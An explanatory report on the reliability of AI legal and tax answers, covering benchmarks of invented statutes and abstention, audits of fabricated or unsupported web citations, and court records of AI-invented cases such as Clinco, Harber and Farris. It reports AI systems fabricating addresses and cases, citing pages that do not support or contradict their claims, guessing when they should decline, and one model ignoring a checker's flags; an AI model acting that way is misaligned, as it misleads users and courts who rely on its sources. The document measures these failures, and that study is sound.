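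The best models had also almost stopped inventing statutes. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, all of which existed, while 53% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, did not. But even with search, the commercial models' citations only partly matched the court's, scoring 0.46 to 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For someone using a leading assistant, a real law that doesn't apply is probably now a bigger danger than an invented one.

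The Polish and Thai tools both searched closed collections of national law, so their searches could not return foreign statutes or copied blog posts. Thailand also has tens of millions of people and a large digital collection of its statutes. The tools' performance is therefore weak evidence of how reliable an assistant would be when searching the open web for a Guernsey tenancy rule or a town ordinance.

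Some legal assistants search the open web when their own collection fails. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, includes instructions for an agent that searches the web for local regulations and foreign law, or when its legal database returns nothing useful. The agent may run at most two web searches on a disputed point. It must accept a summary as a valid result if the summary states an explicit rule, for example by citing an article of a named law. Under these instructions, the agent could stop searching after finding one web page that misstates a local rule.

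### How often models abstain

The South Korean study also measured how often models abstained when they lacked a provision they needed. Each of its 3,395 multiple-choice questions required two linked provisions, and the researchers withheld one. In 72% of cases, GPT-4o correctly answered that it couldn't tell, and four open-weight models did so in 43–54%. When the models failed to abstain, some of their answers may still have been right, because they could answer 56–67% of the questions correctly with no documents, but a user would have had no source to check. Further training on legal texts made two of the models more accurate when they had both provisions but less likely to abstain when they had only one.

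The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing on a larger scale. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, including law. The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right:

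hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a model with a rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and a model with a rate of 4% would give wrong answers to about two.

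A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, but it is a tiny model that probably declines most questions.

The models in this test have no search or other tools, so the rates measure how readily they guess from memory. An assistant whose search has found nothing is in a similar position, and one built on a model that often guesses is probably more likely to make up a local rule. But the percentages don't apply directly to legal questions, because they combine all six fields, the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US and UK. Ordinary users also rarely tell an assistant that it may decline to answer. Search could make guessing more common, as it did for unanswerable questions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*.

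Training may be part of the cause. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. In another study it cites, models given incomplete requests silently assumed the missing facts 41% of the time. A tenant who doesn't name the island could easily get an answer that assumes one.

Training can also reduce guessing. Developers often train assistants with reward models, which score possible answers. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues built pairs of legal answers in which the better one was more faithful to its sources, or declined to answer when the sources were insufficient. Extra training made models up to 25.6 percentage points better at choosing the better answer in each pair.

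*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard, in which a tax research tool declines to answer if even the best passage it finds is not similar enough to the question. This would catch searches that find nothing relevant but could easily miss a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, because an English page about deposits closely resembles a question about deposits in Guernsey. The software would also have to check which jurisdiction each source covers. Until assistants do this reliably, the tenant can open the link and check which jurisdiction's law it describes.

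## Audits of the sources that assistants cite

Opening a cited link helps only if the page exists, contains the claim and states the law that applies. There is much more evidence on broken links than on citations to the wrong law, because software can check whether thousands of pages exist. Deciding whether a page supports a claim takes judgement, which researchers usually leave to a language model, and deciding whether the page states the right law also takes legal knowledge.

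### Addresses that don't open

Rao and colleagues checked the links in answers that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had collected for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research questions, half in Chinese and half in English. Depending on which of the ten systems wrote the answers, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links failed to open. Rao's team classed 3.0% to 13.3% as fabricated, because they didn't open and the Wayback Machine had no copy. The table shows six of the ten systems.

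| System | Addresses | Didn't open | Fabricated | Dead link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

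The paper gives the size of this test as 53,090 addresses, but the counts in its table for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the dataset.

Deep research agents did worse as a group because almost three quarters of their addresses came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than six of the eight ordinary systems. Most of its failures were dead links, which suggests that it took real addresses from a slightly outdated search index. None of the roughly 110 failed addresses from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions were dead links. The archive had no copy of any of them, so the models probably generated them instead of copying them from search results.

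A second test covered 168,021 web addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave when answering questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of these addresses, 8.2% failed to open. The paper lists rates only for the ten worst and five best fields. Law is in neither group, so its rate must lie between 6.2% and 8.3%. These rates include both dead links and fabricated addresses.

The second test is weaker evidence of what users see, because the researchers took the addresses from the lists of pages that each company's search tool returned, and an answer may not cite every page listed. The use of these lists may also explain why 18% of GPT-5.1's addresses were Reddit pages, although the prompt specified scholarly sources.

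### When a real page counts as fabricated

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they didn't count a page as a failure if it blocked their software. But nearly all of those pages were live, which means that few of their addresses can have been fabricated.

The opposite error, counting a real page as fabricated, may be larger. The team used a real browser to retry 65 addresses that had given connection errors, and about half led to working sites. The main count treats a connection error as a failure, so a real page that gave one would wrongly count as fabricated if it had no archived copy. In law, this could matter most for obscure pages, such as a small town's ordinances, which the archive seems less likely to have copied. But a made-up address can also pass the test if the site returns a generic page instead of an error.

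*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more cautious rule. Its software checks the archive only when a site reports that the page doesn't exist, and it puts unclear cases in a separate category. The paper calls addresses with no archived copy "likely" fabricated, which better describes what this method can establish.

### Newer models and consumer apps

The systems that Rao's team tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models seem to do better. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, at least 94% of the links from each of eleven commercial models opened, even though blocked and paywalled pages counted as failures. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159. Fabricated addresses are probably a smaller problem now than the 13% figure suggests. However, Onweller's team ran the models inside a research agent it had set up, not in the consumer apps.

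Citations can differ greatly between a model's API and the consumer app. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the websites that models and consumer products cited when answering questions about mental health. GPT-5.4 mini, tested through the API, searched the web for only half of the requests, and its other answers had no citations. In English it cited 21 different websites, while ChatGPT cited 641. Google's and Perplexity's models were much closer to their consumer products.

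### Models that check their own links

Broken links are the easiest citation problem to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that opens an address, looks for an archived copy if the site returns a "page not found" error, and labels the address as live, dead, probably fabricated or unknown. They then gave the program to three models so the models could test their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer.

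Across 435 questions, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also labels 1.8% of GPT-5.1's proposed addresses as probably fabricated, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% unless the model dropped some of them before its final answer.

The checker works only if the model acts on its results. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 nano called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had flagged, and 48 fabricated addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. Even with the better models, the checker couldn't classify 10–20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests.

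The repair also doesn't check what a page contains. A model could replace a fabricated address with a working link to a page that doesn't mention the claim, and the answer would still pass. For the tenant with the deposit dispute, that might be worse than a broken link, which at least shows that something is wrong.

### Whether the page supports the claim

DeepResearch Bench measures support with a score called citation accuracy. An LLM judge lists every statement in a report that has a link and merges those that repeat the same fact from the same page. Software then fetches the text of each page, and the judge decides whether the text gives enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement–page pairs that pass, so it is similar to citation precision. Statements without a link don't affect the score.

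Du and colleagues report a citation accuracy of 90% for Perplexity Deep Research, 84% for Grok Deeper Search, 81% for Gemini's deep research tool and 78% for OpenAI's. Ordinary models with search ranged from 39% to 94%, with two Claude models scoring highest. Perplexity had the best deep research score, but its Sonar Reasoning Pro model had the worst score overall, so the brand alone is a poor guide to citation accuracy.

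These scores may be too high for systems that fabricate addresses. Rao and colleagues point out that tests of whether a source supports a statement usually assume that the page can be retrieved. If the benchmark left out pages that didn't open, Gemini's 81% would apply only to pages that did. With 13.3% of its addresses fabricated, about 71% of all its citations would then lead to a real page that supported the statement (0.867 × 0.814 ≈ 0.71).

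Onweller's audit used stricter rules, so its lower scores for support, 39–77%, don't show that models have got worse since 2025. It failed a claim if the judge was uncertain, and it treated each link as the source for all the uncited sentences before it. The judge that rated relevance also saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the fact check, a claim based on a later section of a long statute would have failed even if it was right.

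*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that Perplexity built from its users' requests, gives a separate result for law, which neither audit does. It has 100 deep research tasks in ten fields. A language model rewrote the requests to remove personal details and add context, and experts, including attorneys, developed the scoring rubrics. Law scores ranged from 62.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini agent to 90.2% for Perplexity's own product running on Claude Opus 4.6. Six of the seven systems scored higher in law than in any other field.

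A high law score on DRACO is weak evidence of good legal citations, because on average only 3.3 of the 33.2 criteria for a law task concern citations. The benchmark gives a separate score for citation quality only across all ten fields combined, and the systems earned 42.1% to 64.6% on it.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. The best overall score fell from 70.5% to 50.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Perplexity tried three judges, and its own product came first with all of them. The company has an interest in that result, but it sent tasks back for revision if its product scored above 90% on them, which would have made the test harder for that product.

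### Where in the process mistakes arise

A deep research system often divides the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A fact can lose its citation or change its meaning each time one agent passes it to another.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. An LLM judge compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that the agent had received. It sorted the mistakes into four types:

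- **Hallucination:** the material doesn't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence cites only some of the sources it needs.

The researchers traced bad sentences in the final report back through the agents to find where the mistake began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the mistakes began with the orchestrator. About 31% of all the mistakes in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were lost or incomplete citations. So in many cases the system had found support for a statement but did not pass it on to the reader.

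Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sampled sentences, compared with 47–71% for "researcher" agents, which combined several documents. On a legal question, a system might correctly summarise one page on the English deposit rule and another on the Welsh rule, but then merge the two rules when it combines the summaries.

The team tested two simple changes to AI-Q separately. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the other, they gave it short extracts from the pages instead of the researchers' notes. Each change raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so these gains could be partly chance. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%.

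The judge's verdict exactly matched the human one on 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate. Hirsch and colleagues didn't test commercial products, whose internal steps outsiders can't normally see. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, had a citation recall of only 7.1% and often attached invented statistics to its sources. The model's capability may therefore matter more than how a system divides the work.

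### Whether the source is the right law

An LLM judge is less reliable when the cited source covers the right legal topic but makes a different point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that leading models accept such citations 40–63% of the time. A general audit of whether sources support claims could therefore pass many legal citations that a lawyer would reject.

In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed a test specifically for legal citations. They started with 13,622 Chinese legal research documents and kept 72 that cited at least one case and at least five statutes or other rules. They turned each document into a task with a main question and a list of subtopics, and asked seven systems to write a full research report.

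The benchmark gives each citation three scores between 0 and 1. Existence asks whether a legal database contains the source. A citation to legislation that has expired or isn't yet in force earns half a point. Fidelity asks whether the report describes the source accurately, and applicability asks whether the source supports the specific claim. A report's trust score is the average of the three scores multiplied together:

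trust = (1/N) Σ (existence × fidelity × applicability)

N is the number of citations in the report. If the report cites an expired statute and leaves out a key condition when describing it, that citation would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, even if the statute supports the claim.

Two other scores measure completeness. Coverage is how fully the report addresses the expected points, and support is how much legal authority it cites for them, whether or not the citations are sound. The final score is (coverage + support) × trust, with a maximum of 2.

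| System | Type | Coverage | Support | Trust | Final | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli Deep Research | Deep research | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | General, no search | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | General, no search | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek | General, no search | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 8.5 |
| Deli Legal AI | Legal product | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 7.9 |
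| Qwen Deep Research | Deep research | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 19.2 |
| Farui | Legal product | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The top four final scores are too close to rank those systems with confidence. Farui's first place for trust is also misleading, because a report with no citations automatically gets a trust score of 1. When Li and colleagues averaged over individual citations to legislation instead of over reports, Farui's existence score was 0.66, while the other six systems scored between 0.91 and 0.95.

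The systems did worse on court cases than on legislation. Qwen Deep Research, the only system in the table to cite more than 22 cases, had an existence score of 0.77 for cases and 0.92 for legislation. Some of the cases that weren't found may be real, because a source earns no credit if it isn't in the benchmark's databases.

### Three mistakes in Chinese legal reports

The paper gives one example of each kind of mistake. Deli Deep Research cited a "Public Data Management Regulation", which sounds official but doesn't match any law the researchers could find. A careful reader who searched for the exact title would probably have become suspicious.

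Qwen Deep Research cited a real appeal judgment about a family's land and wrote that the court had treated one clause of an agreement as a gift. One of the parties had argued this, but the court had rejected it. A reader who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

The same system claimed that a gift of property in a divorce agreement isn't subject to the ordinary right to revoke gifts, and cited Article 186 of the Contract Law. That article lets a donor revoke a gift before transferring the property, with a few exceptions, none of which is for divorce agreements. The article is real, but it gives more support to the opposite claim. The Civil Code replaced the Contract Law in 2021, so even an accurate reading of the article could be out of date for a recent agreement.

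### What search and checking changed

Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3.6-Plus search tools one at a time. A search of legislation raised its support score from 0.32 to 0.34 and its trust score from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a search of court cases raised support to 0.49 but lowered trust to 0.74. Case citations across all the reports rose from 4 to 146, and many were unsound. Adding web search lowered support to 0.42 and left trust at 0.74. The differences in trust are small, and chance could explain some of them, but the extra tools didn't make the citations much more reliable.

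Checking the citations afterwards helped more. A model revised each report that had been produced with legislation and case search. Telling the model only which sources didn't exist raised trust from 0.74 to 0.81. Also telling it which descriptions were inaccurate and which sources didn't support their claims raised trust to 0.89. Support fell from 0.49 to 0.42 because the model removed some authorities, including about half of the cases.

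The same method supplied the feedback and marked the revised reports, so some of the gain may come from fitting the reports to the checker rather than from better legal analysis. However, the checker gave the same label as a legal expert in about 90% of 837 sampled judgements. The benchmark covers one country and only tasks that call for many legal authorities, so its scores don't apply directly to a short question from a tenant. The comparison is still useful for developers, because removing invented sources fixed less than half of what the full check fixed.

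### Why more citations don't make an answer more reliable

Reports with more citations tend to contain more bad ones. If 5% of a system's citations are unsound, a report with 20 citations will contain one bad citation on average, while most reports with two will contain none. That alone wouldn't make long reports worse, since they also contain more good citations. But in several audits, reports with more citations also had a higher share of bad ones.

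The most direct evidence comes from Onweller and colleagues, who varied the number of tool calls that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. The models may have confused facts from different sources as the amount of material grew, which would fit the high error rates that Hirsch's team found when agents combined documents. The scoring rule may exaggerate the fall, because one link in a long report may have to support more sentences.

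In LegalCiteTrust, systems that cited more authorities had lower trust scores, with a rank correlation of −0.92 across nine system versions. Four of the nine are versions of Qwen3.6-Plus, so this is weaker evidence than nine separate systems would provide. Rao's results are mixed. OpenAI Deep Research cited about 41 web addresses per question and fabricated a smaller share of them than GPT-4.1, which cited three or four. The number of sources a system lists seems to matter less than how it handles them.

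Several citations can also provide only one piece of evidence, or none, if the websites copied one another. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that a checking method using GPT-5.6 Luna accepted a reference to an academic paper that doesn't exist, because a web page reproduced the paper's title and its supposed authors' names. Invented legal cases could spread in the same way.

A link does not prove that the assistant used the page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's decision to attach a citation could be separated from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Rao and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 57% of citations, the model answered from memory and then cited a page that seemed to match. Such a citation is still useful if the page supports the claim. But a model that remembers an expired rule could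 easily find an old page that agrees with it, and citing more pages of the same age would make the answer look better supported without making it more current.

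## Court records of invented citations

Court records can show what happens when somebody relies on a bad citation, which an audit can't do by counting them. In *Clinco v. Commissioner* (Holmes, 2026), a lawyer cited four cases to the US Tax Court to support one argument, and three of them appear not to exist.

### Three missing cases in the US Tax Court

The IRS had audited the 2015 tax return of Peter Clinco, who owned a restaurant in Los Angeles, and concluded that the restaurant's receipts were about $2.2 million higher than reported. Clinco's lawyer argued that the formal notice of the extra tax was invalid because no IRS employee had signed it in ink.

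The main authority for this was "Cacchillo v. Commissioner, 130 T.C. 132 (2008)". A citation in this form gives a volume and a page, so anyone with the volume can check it. Page 132 of volume 130 is in the middle of a different case, about when one spouse can escape the tax owed on a joint return. The pages cited for "Miller v. Commissioner" and "Tefel v. Commissioner" also belong to unrelated cases. A real *Miller v. Commissioner* exists, but it dates from 1984 and mentions only in passing that the IRS sent a notice.

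The IRS listed the doubtful citations in its answering brief. The lawyer's reply didn't explain them, and its table of authorities included "Cacchillo" again. Judge Mark Holmes rejected the argument about the signature, noting that courts had settled the question before the Second World War. The Clincos also lost most of the rest of the case because they lacked evidence. The invented cases probably didn't change the result, but the IRS and the court spent time tracing them.

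Holmes imposed no sanction and wrote that some embarrassment was "enough for now". He also noted that the record doesn't clearly show whether the lawyer used AI. The Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* describes Clinco as apparently the first Tax Court case on the problem. More precisely, it is the first opinion, since Holmes mentions that the court had already dealt with invented authorities in orders.

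### Taxpayers without a lawyer

The best-known British tax case is *Harber v HMRC* (2023). HMRC charged Felicity Harber a £3,265 penalty for failing to tell it that she owed capital gains tax on a property she had sold. She appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears most UK tax appeals, and gave it summaries of nine decisions in which taxpayers had successfully argued that they had a reasonable excuse. She said the summaries came from a friend in a solicitor's office.

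Neither HMRC's representative nor the tribunal could find any of the nine cases. Some resembled real cases that other taxpayers had lost, and six used the American spelling "favor". The tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had generated them. It accepted that Harber didn't know the cases were invented and didn't know how to check them. She lost the appeal, but the tribunal said it would have reached the same decision without them.

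Someone in Harber's position is much less able to spot a false case than Clinco's lawyer was, and tribunals seem to take this into account. In January 2026 the same tribunal considered a taxpayer's inaccurate use of AI in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (Allatt, 2026). HMRC wanted the tribunal to strike out the appeal, which would have ended it, but the judge refused.

The US Tax Court hasn't settled how to respond when a filing cites an invented case. People represent themselves in over three quarters of its cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*. Holmes said in an interview that because these filers aren't lawyers, they don't breach professional ethics by citing an invented case, so the court would need another basis for a sanction. California's tax appeals body first addressed the problem in July 2026, when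 it warned parties to verify that the cases they cite exist, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California Tax Tribunal Mulls AI Rules as Fake Citations Surface* (2026).

Other American courts have fined people who represented themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 such sanctions by March 2026, the largest of which exceeded $66,000. Invented citations were often only one of several reasons for the sanction.

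### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. His database held 206 in July 2025. By late November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. The material is usually an invented case, but it can also be a false quotation or another kind of AI-generated argument. An opponent's allegation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions where a court discussed AI use without confirming it.

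Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October 2026. Lee (2026) keeps a separate list for the UK in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, with looser rules that allow suspected and disputed cases.

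| Collection | Entries | People representing themselves | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, worldwide, November 2026 | 2,334 | Most | More than 800 |
| Charlotin, US entries, October 2026 | 1,492 | 885 (59%) | 587 (39%) |
| Lee, UK, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |

Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database were marked as having led to a professional sanction. The database also records payments, which include both penalties and opponents' legal fees. The median payment was $3,000.

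The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. In February, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had written that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

But the latest figures are probably incomplete. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 cases, more than the 117 that Charlotin had recorded for the whole quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were probably older decisions. Courts also decide cases months after the parties file their briefs, so a fall in 2026 partly reflects how people used AI in 2025.

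### False citations from paid legal databases

Some lawyers in these cases used products built for legal research. The clearest example is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal against a prison sentence for drug offences. A member of the defence lawyer's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to create a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours.

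The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that don't appear in the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed an increase in a defendant's sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld the increase. The cases were all real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed these errors.

The lawyer admitted that the false quotations came from AI and accepted responsibility. The court refused to pay for the work on the appeal, referred the matter for possible discipline and appointed a new lawyer. The client had to wait for new briefs before the court would consider the sentence. The lawyer's office acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that it was therefore a newer product than those in the 2024 tests of legal databases.

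In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 over eight invented citations. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) attributes them to one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". The ruling, *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), also stresses the role of local lawyers, who promise the court that colleagues from elsewhere will follow its rules.

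Lawyers can be wrong about which tool produced an error, or what the tool was doing. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a case in which lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that eight filings cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer who had used the AI wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. Farris is stronger evidence because the file name supports the lawyer's account, but one confirmed case isn't enough to estimate how often CoCounsel makes such errors.

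Invented cases can also enter legal databases through the opinions that expose them. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how databases represent these cases. A search for "Cacchillo v. Commissioner" can now lead to the Clinco opinion and articles about it, so a reader has to open the result to learn that Cacchillo doesn't exist.

### Why the counts are not error rates

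The database counts failures but not successful uses of AI, so it can't show how often AI fails. If 1,000 filings contained invented cases, that would be 10% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.1% of a million. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". But in 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had found, as MPR News (2025) reports. Both statements could be true, because courts handle millions of cases.

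*Pro Se Automation* gives a partial measure of how common AI use is in court filings. It used a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, filed in US federal courts from 2019 to 2026. Software flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as containing AI-generated text, compared with almost none before AI tools became common. AI use therefore seems common enough for the recorded failures to be a small share of it. But the study doesn't show how many of the flagged complaints contained errors, and complaints are only one type of filing.

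The records also leave out errors that nobody noticed. A judge or an opponent who looks up an invented case is likely to discover that it doesn't exist, but may accept a real case that doesn't support the argument. The number of invented cases could therefore fall while the number of misdescribed ones rises. Most wrong answers never reach a court. For example, a taxpayer may use an expired rate in a return that HMRC doesn't question.

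Comparing groups is risky too. People representing themselves make up most of the entries, but they may use AI more often, and opponents may check their citations more carefully. Lee warns that the UK percentages don't show which group makes more errors. American entries dominate Charlotin's collection partly because US court documents are easier to obtain. A researcher at Stanford CIS (2025) downloaded 117 American entries labelled as involving lawyers or their staff, and found that two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

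The largest gap in the court records on assistants with web search is that courts rarely identify the tool. Of Vaquill's 587 entries on American lawyers, 466 (79%) list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". About 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and three name Perplexity. Even the entries that name ChatGPT don't show whether search was on, which matters because a model answering from memory is more likely to invent a case than one that has searched for it.

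A British case from 2026 is a rare exception. A senior prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, neither web search nor legal training prevented the error.

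### Who bears the loss

Professionals are responsible for the documents they file, whatever tool produced them. In Farris, the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify every citation, even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

American tax advisers have a similar duty under Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS. Section 10.22 requires due diligence in preparing returns and other documents, and in checking the accuracy of what advisers tell clients and the Treasury. Advisers who rely on another person's work are presumed diligent if they took reasonable care in choosing and supervising that person. A chatbot isn't a person, so this presumption probably doesn't cover reliance on its answers. The Journal of Accountancy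 reports that the IRS has since issued guidelines that apply many of the Circular 230 duties to the use of AI. Penalties for breaching the Circular range from censure to disbarment from practice before the IRS.

A taxpayer who asked a chatbot directly still owes the correct tax, plus interest if the payment is late. If Jill had filed a return with ChatGPT's first figure and the IRS decided she had been negligent, it could add a penalty of 20% of the $1,315 shortfall, or $263. She could try to avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Relying on a competent adviser who had all the facts can support that defence, but relying on a chatbot is a much weaker argument, because the chatbot has no professional qualification and its maker warns that it can be wrong.

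In the UK, the penalty for a careless error can reach 30% of the missing tax, or £120 on the £400 shortfall from the expired capital gains rate. The tribunal may uphold a penalty even if it believes the taxpayer acted honestly, as it did in Harber.

Recovering the money from the chatbot's provider would be difficult. In 2025, OpenAI told users in its terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. For US users, it also capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Consumer law can override such terms in some countries, but the user would still have to prove that the company owed a duty and that the answer caused the loss.

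Someone who receives bad advice from a regulated UK financial adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. A general chatbot's provider isn't normally regulated as an adviser, so its users don't have this protection. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail financial services for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has raised the question of compensation when AI causes a loss. A solution limited to financial services wouldn't cover most tax and legal questions, because the FCA doesn't regulate ordinary tax advice or legal advice on a tenancy.

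An American lawsuit could test whether an AI provider is liable for its assistant's legal advice. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Because the insurer brought the case, winning it would not directly compensate the woman.

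From 9 December 2026, European Union member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes software companies liable for harm by treating software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it won't help someone who pays a tax penalty because a chatbot was wrong.
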